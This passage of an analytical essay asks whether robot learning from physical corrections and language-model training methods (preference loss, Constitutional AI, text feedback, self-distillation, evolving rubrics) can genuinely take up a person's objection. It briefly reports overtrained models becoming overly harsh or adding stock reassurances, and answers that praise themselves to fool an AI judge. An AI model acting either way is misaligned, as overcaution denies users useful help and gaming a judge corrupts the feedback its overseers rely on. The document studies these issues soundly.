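| 1 | 33% | 67% | 95% |
| 2 | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 33% | 9% | 0.2% |

A high $\beta$ best explains her choice if she makes the push that takes the least effort, and a $\beta$ of 0 best explains it if she makes the one that takes the most. A $\beta$ of 0 means this objective does nothing to explain why she pushed.

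Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance and looked for the best available objective. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate $\beta$ along with the weights. If the most probable value of $\beta$ is below a threshold under *every* available objective, the robot can report that its list of objectives is probably incomplete.

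Checking every objective takes too long while someone is pushing. For pushes, the software therefore compares the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the easiest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Suppose there are two dimensions and the effort weight is 1. She pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit down, when 1 unit down alone would have lowered the cup just as much. The estimate is $2/(2 \times 9) \approx 0.11$, which is low because the sideways effort makes no sense if she just wanted the cup lower. If she had pushed 1 unit down and only 0.2 sideways, the estimate would be 25.

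### Learning less from the push

One response is to learn less when confidence is low. The 2018 method multiplies the update by $p$, the estimated probability that the push was about a listed feature. With $p = 0.05$, the weight on height rises by 0.01 instead of 0.2.

To calibrate this, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a real robot arm to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. The researchers then analysed the same pushes with different lists of features. Estimated confidence was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting ($p = 0.0017$).

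Another 12 people corrected a robot that learned as they pushed. In some tasks it carried the cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. When the feature was missing from the list, cautious learning brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than ordinary learning did ($p = 0.001$). The two methods did about equally well when the feature was on the list.

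Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted. For her, being ignored this way isn't much better than having a noise model discount her vote as an error.

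### Teaching the robot a new feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use low confidence as a reason to ask for help:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the software finds that its features don't explain the push.
2. The robot asks her for "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, she places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions.
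3. A small neural network learns a feature that decreases along each trace.
4. The software adds the feature to the objective with a weight of 0, then uses the original push to update the weight.

A trace gives many comparisons because every point on it should score higher than every later point. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 points, and a trace of that length gives $39 \times 38 / 2 = 741$ comparisons. Ten such traces give more than 7,000.

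With traces from an expert on a real robot arm, the method learned objectives closer to the true ones than a neural network did from complete demonstrations of the task. This held for every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more points on average.

The researchers also had 12 people teach three features in a simulator, because the pandemic kept them from using the real arm. The participants' features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's ($p = 0.096$), though a study this small could easily miss a difference. Objectives built on the participants' features were still more accurate than objectives learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot, but an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights.

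All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore doesn't show whether someone who feels that the robot is doing something wrong can work out which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. In the 2022 extension, where people taught every feature from scratch, the advantage over learning from demonstrations was less clear when novices did the teaching in simulation.

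### When the alarm is wrong

A careless push can look exactly like one meant to correct for a feature the robot lacks. If someone wants the cup lower but pushes 3 units sideways and 1 down, the estimate is again 0.11. The robot would then ask the person to teach it a feature it already has.

A person's guidance can also seem to fit none of the robot's objectives when the person behaves sensibly but in a way the model doesn't predict. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot arm while keeping the cup close to the table, which was a listed feature. By the robot's measure, the best path drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. No objective stood out clearly in the single demonstration that the researchers show, but the 12 demonstrations together identified the right one.

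The software can also fail to detect a correction that its objectives cannot explain. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, which wasn't a listed feature, the estimate was correctly low under every objective. But from a different starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. For one of these, the software inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

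A richer set of objectives makes this second mistake more likely, because any single push will usually fit one of them. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem and think only more varied data can solve it. A person may therefore have to correct the robot many times, in different situations, before the software detects that its objectives leave something out.

### Language models and reward models

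Later robots can ask in words. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) estimate a separate $\beta$ for each feature. If the distance to a laptop varies a lot across someone's demonstrations, she may not care about it, or she may have been concentrating on keeping a cup upright. The robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, the robot learned the objective better with such questions than with random ones.

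This addresses a different problem, because the laptop is already on the list of candidate features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which comparisons to show people, and also assumes such a list. Designers can have a language model write the list, but the person who objects still depends on the model to include her concern.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let an agent's list of goals change during a conversation. Their shopping agent might start with "buy cake ingredients", then add "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and drops unlikely ones, without waiting for a sign that the current goals can't explain what the user said. The researchers, who include Bobu, report that this improved alignment with users'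 intentions in shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated conversations.

This system comes closest of the later ones to what the objector needs, because a sentence can add a goal. But the goals belong to the user, who in this case is the parent, and the objector isn't part of that conversation. A language model also selects which goals to keep. In an earlier version, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), the model could remove goals it classed as "unlikely, undesirable, or unsafe".

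Similar work exists on reward models for chatbots and image generators, though it doesn't appear to come from the robot research. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) replaces a reward model's hidden parameters with a written list of criteria learned from people's preferences. A developer can read and edit the list, so it would be easy to add a criterion the objector wants.

Automatic methods for finding criteria would probably miss the objector's complaint, which is about what A and B have in common. The method in *RightDiff* (2026) derives criteria from the differences between two answers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes checking that a rubric supports the preference people recorded. A rubric that only tested whether an answer questions the need to stop the flapping would fail this check, because A and B do equally badly on it.

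Feature traces suggest a better approach. The objector could write or choose five answers, ordered from one that seriously questions whether the flapping needs to stop to one that assumes it does. That would give ten pairwise comparisons about what she objects to. She would need answers beyond A and B, and some way to tell the developer what the series was about.

### A new feature but the same task

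Teaching the robot a feature can change how it carries the cup but not whether it does. In these experiments, the planning software fixes the start and the destination before it uses any features. If someone pushes the arm because she wants the cup left on the shelf, no feature or weight will keep it there. The robot may learn to take a wider path around her and put the cup on the table anyway.

The objector could have the same trouble. If the developer treats "explain how to stop the flapping" as the task, a new feature can make the explanation gentler or add a warning, but her answer C would still count as failing the task.

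The robot experiments also avoid the problem of whose objection should succeed, because each robot learns from one person at a time. That person can add a feature without asking anyone else. If two people in a household wanted the arm to keep different distances from them, somebody would have to decide how to combine their wishes.

### The five questions

1. Can the objector state a reason? She can't do so in words with the early robots. A feature trace lets her show what she was correcting, provided she can show it by moving the arm.

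2. Does anyone read it as an objection? No person does. Low confidence under every objective marks the push as one that the list can't explain, but the software can't tell an objection from a clumsy push.

3. What may it change? With cautious learning, it changes less than an ordinary push would. With Feature Expansive Reward Learning, it can add a feature to the objective, which is the robot's version of the rule. The task stays the same.

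4. Does the objector get an answer? Feature Expansive Reward Learning responds with a request for traces, and she can then see whether the robot moves differently. A cautious robot gives her no sign that it has discounted her push.

5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? Feature Expansive Reward Learning goes back to the push that prompted the request and learns from it again using the new feature. It doesn't go back to earlier pushes that it may have misread.

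## Can training that minimises a loss take up an objection?

When no feature explained a push, the robot could ask for a new one, because its designers had added that step to the learning procedure. Ordinary chatbot training has no such step. It adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the loss, and there is a simple argument that a process like this can never take up an objection:

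1. Training changes a model only through the gradient of a loss, which shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss.
2. A judgement therefore affects the model only by its effect on the loss.
3. The developer fixes the options, the question and the rule before training computes the loss.
4. An objection claims that one of these three is wrong.
5. So training can't change the thing the objection is about. It can only count the judgement that came with it.

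With $\theta$ for the parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of each step, an update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

If $L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for the ten votes about flapping, its gradient is used to change $\theta$ and doesn't specify any change to answer A or answer B. The formula doesn't include the question the developer asked, so the gradient would have been identical if the developer had asked which answer was longer and the votes had split the same way.

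The first two premises are hard to deny. Premise 3 is weaker, since some newer methods change the options or the rule during training. The step from premise 2 to the conclusion also has a gap, because a comment can affect the loss in a different way than a vote does.

### The copying test

Copying an objection is one way to test whether a process counts it or takes it up. This test is proposed here and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose a software fault stores the objector's record a hundred times. There are now seven votes for A and 102 for B, so the fitted gap between A and B falls from 0.85 to $\ln(7/102) \approx -2.68$, and the reward model predicts that 94% of people prefer B. An editor who reads the comments finds the same sentence a hundred times and still has only one reason to consider.

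Copies of a record shouldn't matter under either the evidence model or the authority model that Coyne describes, because they add no new evidence and no new person. If a hundred people had each written the comment, the number would matter because it would show how common the view is.

The test isn't enough by itself. A process that ignores the comment passes it, and so does one that deletes duplicates and then counts. A person can also fail it, like the manager who removes a prompt just to stop the emails. The test needs to be paired with one that keeps the number of comments fixed and changes what they say. If "neither answer should assume the flapping must stop" and "neither answer should use semicolons" lead to the same result, the process hasn't responded to the reason.

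### People can rewrite the loss

The argument applies only to the training step. A developer can still take up an objection elsewhere in its process, just as a legislature can amend a bill even though the clerk who counts its votes can't.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example from Anthropic, where researchers trained models using AI judgements based on written principles. Overtrained models became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the models' behaviour seemed to improve.

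Constitutional AI was designed partly to let researchers change the objective without collecting new human labels, which makes it easier to take up an objection. But the critics in this case were the researchers themselves. They wrote that they had chosen their 16 principles in an ad hoc way and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

An ordinary reward model has no written rule for people to dispute. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, an OpenAI project, try to recover one. They train a language model to write rubrics, and score each rubric by how closely an AI judge using it reproduces the reward model's choices. According to its rubric, one reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's users appears to prefer "taking the user's premise as valid rather than questioning it". This is almost exactly what the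 objector is complaining about.

The recovered rubric only approximates the reward model, since the rubrics for that population matched about 76% of the model's choices. Sodhi and colleagues also say it's unclear whether editing a rubric would reliably change a chatbot trained with it. Still, a developer who reads that line can ask whether anyone wanted it.

This reply seems right to me, but only if somebody reads the objections and has the power to act on them. A process with such people outside the training loop can recognise an objection, answer it and change the rule, so it can meet all three strengths of uptake. A developer can always rewrite the loss, so if that possibility alone counted as openness to change, every process would have it.

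### Written criticism as training data

Other methods train on what a critic writes. In Constitutional AI the critic is a model, and the first stage works like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to bring out harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The software picks one of the 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer in light of it.
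3. The model rewrites the answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers train another model to write the revised answers when it sees only the original prompt.

The second stage is ordinary preference training, except that an AI model makes the choices about harmlessness, each time under a randomly chosen principle.

A revision is a new answer, so this training isn't limited to options somebody supplied. Given a principle about harmless habits, the revision step could turn answer A into something like answer C, which includes a question about what the flapping does for the boy. So premise 3 is false for the options. But the critic applies the principles and cannot dispute them.

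The critique may not have mattered much. When the researchers skipped it and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The large models were probably responding to the principle rather than to the reasons in the critique.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used criticism from people. Annotators read a model's summary of a Reddit post and described its most important shortcoming in their own words. A language model wrote five revisions with this feedback in view and picked the one that seemed to incorporate it best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone. They also had crowdworkers check how often a summary fixed the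 annotator's main point:

| How the summary came about | Fixed the main point |
|---|---|
| A model revised it without seeing the feedback | 30.8% |
| A model revised it with the feedback | 49.6% |
| The same, choosing the best of five revisions | 57.4% |
| A person wrote it from scratch | 74.0% |

The content of the feedback clearly made a difference, but in more than 40% of cases even the best method failed to take up the annotator's main point.

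No step in this procedure checks whether a criticism is right. The selection step checks whether a revision incorporates the feedback, and the mathematical derivation assumes that the feedback is good. An annotator who wanted stricter methods for stopping the flapping would therefore influence the model as readily as the objector would. Scheurer and colleagues show that their method can be seen as Bayesian inference, with the feedback as evidence. But Bayesian inference would count a hundred comments known to be copies as one piece of evidence, while the loss adds up all hundred.

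### Newer training on text feedback

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt a task, showed it a larger model's critique and let it try again. One of their methods trains the model to write good second attempts without the critique. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a model trained this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with 37% after training on rewards alone. In a separate comparison, critiques also worked better than a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the model was learning from the content of the critiques.

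But a fixed reward function $R$ decides which second attempts the model learns from. Training makes a second attempt $y_1$ more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A = R(y_1) - \text{average reward of the first attempts}.$$

Under the rubric that gave answer A 6 out of 6, an answer explaining why the flapping may be worth leaving alone scored 1. If all the first attempts resemble A and the objector's comment leads the model to write the lower-scoring answer, its advantage is $1/6 - 1 \approx -0.83$, so training makes the answer she asked for less likely.

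Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a separate reward function to decide this. They show the model the feedback on its answer and measure how that changes the probability of each word it could have written. The loss is

$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $f$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training moves the model without the feedback towards the model with it. The researchers hold the second set of probabilities fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

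An 8-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems when trained with feedback such as error messages, and 41.2% when trained with GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Larger models gained more from the feedback, and one small model did worse with it than with GRPO, so the benefit seems to depend on how well a model can already use criticism.

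The form of the criticism matters as well. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that criticism matched to the steps of a model's reasoning beat GRPO by 16 points and beat showing the model a reference solution by 5. The reference solution pushed the model to change even the steps it had got right. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a related way to train directly on verbal feedback.

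*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss with whatever the user writes next. In its example, a user asks for only yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less probable, so training discourages them. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test, with similarly modest gains elsewhere.

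Within training, these self-distillation methods are the best answer to the negative argument. A comment still affects the model only through the loss, but it does so by changing the target. Two comments that occur equally often can therefore move the model in opposite directions because their content differs.

Frequency still matters, though. Suppose there are ten comments on the flapping prompt, and treat the model's answer as a single choice between C and anything else. With the objector's comment in view, the model would write C 90% of the time, and with any of the other nine, 10%. If these targets stay fixed, the loss is smallest when the log-odds of C equal the average of the targets' log-odds:

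$$\frac{1-9}{10}\,\ln 9 \approx -1.76,$$

which means writing C about 15% of the time. With a hundred copies of her comment, the figure rises to 86%. What she wrote sets the target of 90%, and the number of copies determines how close the model gets to it.

She also has to be the one whose comments the model learns from. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of the user in the conversation, here the parent. If the model wrote answer C and the parent replied, "I asked how to stop it", training would move the model back towards A. In the programming experiments, an objection to the question itself faces a further problem, because the prompt containing the feedback ends with "Correctly solve the original question."

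### Models that revise their own rubrics

Some methods change the rule while training runs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts with rubrics people wrote. At each training step, a language model compares the chatbot's answers with those of an earlier version of the chatbot. The language model turns important differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, removes duplicates and adds about eight to the rubric for that step. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

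Their mathematical argument for adding criteria supports the objector's case. Suppose the true reward includes criteria that the rubric leaves out, with weights $w_I$. The error in the gradient is then at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1,$$

where the last factor is the total size of the missing weights. Training can go further wrong when the rubric omits something important, and an objection can identify what is missing.

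Other methods revise rubrics for similar reasons. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to do research, added criteria that penalised irrelevant code in answers, and the model wrote less of it. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between answers, but keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores fixed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the chatbot and the rubric generator together, and *EvoRubrics* (2026) develops them as adversaries.

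All of these can change the rule, but the model's own output prompts the change. Rezaei and colleagues tell the model that writes criteria to base each one on an answer it is shown, not on its own knowledge. This is a sensible way to catch tricks, such as an answer that praises itself to fool the judge. But the method would therefore miss an assumption that A and B share, as *RightDiff* would. Removing duplicates lets the method pass the copying test without anyone having objected.

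Even if a person could add the objector's criterion, it might have no effect. The version of GRPO that Rezaei and colleagues use measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the group's average. Suppose four answers score 6, 6, 5 and 3 out of 6, and someone adds a criterion worth 3 points for questioning whether the flapping needs to stop. If none of the four does so, they score 6, 6, 5 and 3 out of 9. Each is still the same number of standard deviations from the average, so the update doesn't change. The new criterion can't affect training until the chatbot writes at least one answer that meets it.

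The two kinds of method could be combined. The objector's comment could lead the model to write answer C, which could then score well on her criterion. CoVal's participants have shown that people can write criteria, and a rubric generator could prompt annotators for criteria it has missed, much as the robot prompted for a feature.

A person should also be able to object to the rubric revisions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that updating a rubric and a model together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria. Developers can't rely on AI judges to detect these problems, because clarifying a rubric can make the judges agree more with one another without agreeing more with experts. A developer could publish each lasting revision with the reason for it, let annotators dispute it, and have a named person resolve disputes.

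Measured against the three strengths of uptake, the training methods compare as follows:

| Method | Recognition | Reasoned answer | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | No | No | No |
| Constitutional AI | Only of a model's own criticism | No | Options |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Often, judging by the revisions | No | Options |
| Song and colleagues | Often, judging by the second attempts | No | Options, if the fixed reward favours them |
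| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Of the user's complaints | No | Options and, in effect, the rule |
| Rezaei and colleagues | No, since nobody objects | No | Rule, within the differences between answers |

"Recognition" here means only that the model's output reflects what the criticism was about. The column for reasoned answers would be the hardest to fill. A developer could have a model reply to every annotator, but the replies could not include reasons for a gradient update, because it isn't a decision that somebody made for a reason.

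### Is uptake just counting at a higher level?

A sceptic might say that when people consider an objection, they are only counting too. The editor who reads the objector's comment weighs it against other considerations and changes the guideline if the total is high enough. On this view, Wikipedia's editors counted reasons instead of votes when they rewrote the definition of "damaging".

We can describe the editor's decision as arithmetic, but it still differs from a count of votes. Changing the text of a comment can't change the count for A and B. If the editor would have decided differently after reading a worse reason, the content of the reason affected her decision. The negative argument has the same gap. A reason can persuade an editor only by changing something in her brain, but that doesn't make persuasion a kind of voting.

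The sceptic is right that the difference can be one of degree, since self-distillation responds to both a comment's content and how often it occurs. Every process also holds something fixed. Wikipedia's editors could rewrite a definition but couldn't add a label to the form, and Polis participants could add a statement but couldn't move the cut-off. A parliament debates under rules of procedure and can't reopen them all at once. A process can therefore take up objections to some things and not others, so a developer who claims uptake should say what was open to change.

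By that standard, counting dissent still differs from taking it up, but the argument that training that minimises a loss cannot take up an objection is too broad. It holds for ordinary preference training. Training on text feedback can do more than count, though none of the methods above fully takes up an objection without people outside the training loop.

### Evidence that a model responded to a reason

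A developer could investigate this by training several copies of the same model on the objector's comment and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the model responds to the reason | If it responds to frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Store the comment a hundred times | Little changes | Its answers change a lot |
| Replace it with an irrelevant complaint, stored as often | The effect disappears | The effect is as strong |
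| Replace it with a bad reason for the same demand | The effect is weaker | The effect is as strong |
| Ask about a girl who hums while she reads | It asks whether the humming needs to stop | It has no basis for treating the cases alike |
| Add that the boy's flapping injures his wrists | It offers ways to help him stop | It still says the flapping may be harmless |

No single row would settle the question. A model can generalise to the humming case from votes alone if enough comparisons favour answers that leave harmless habits alone. The humming result is therefore informative only if the number of comments is small and the same in every version. The wrist injury is a better check because the prompt looks much the same but the objector's reason no longer applies.

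Existing experiments cover part of the second row. Song and colleagues compared full critiques with a bare verdict, and Kleine Buening and colleagues report that irrelevant follow-up messages have little effect on their training signal. But a researcher can check the answers to puzzles, coding tasks and requests for a yes or no. For the flapping prompt, people would have to judge whether the model had applied the reason sensibly, and some of them should be people who think it's a poor reason.

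The third row may be the most revealing. Suppose the replacement comment says that, because flapping cures colds, neither answer should assume the flapping must stop. A model that changes as much for this comment as for the original has followed an instruction regardless of how good the reason was.
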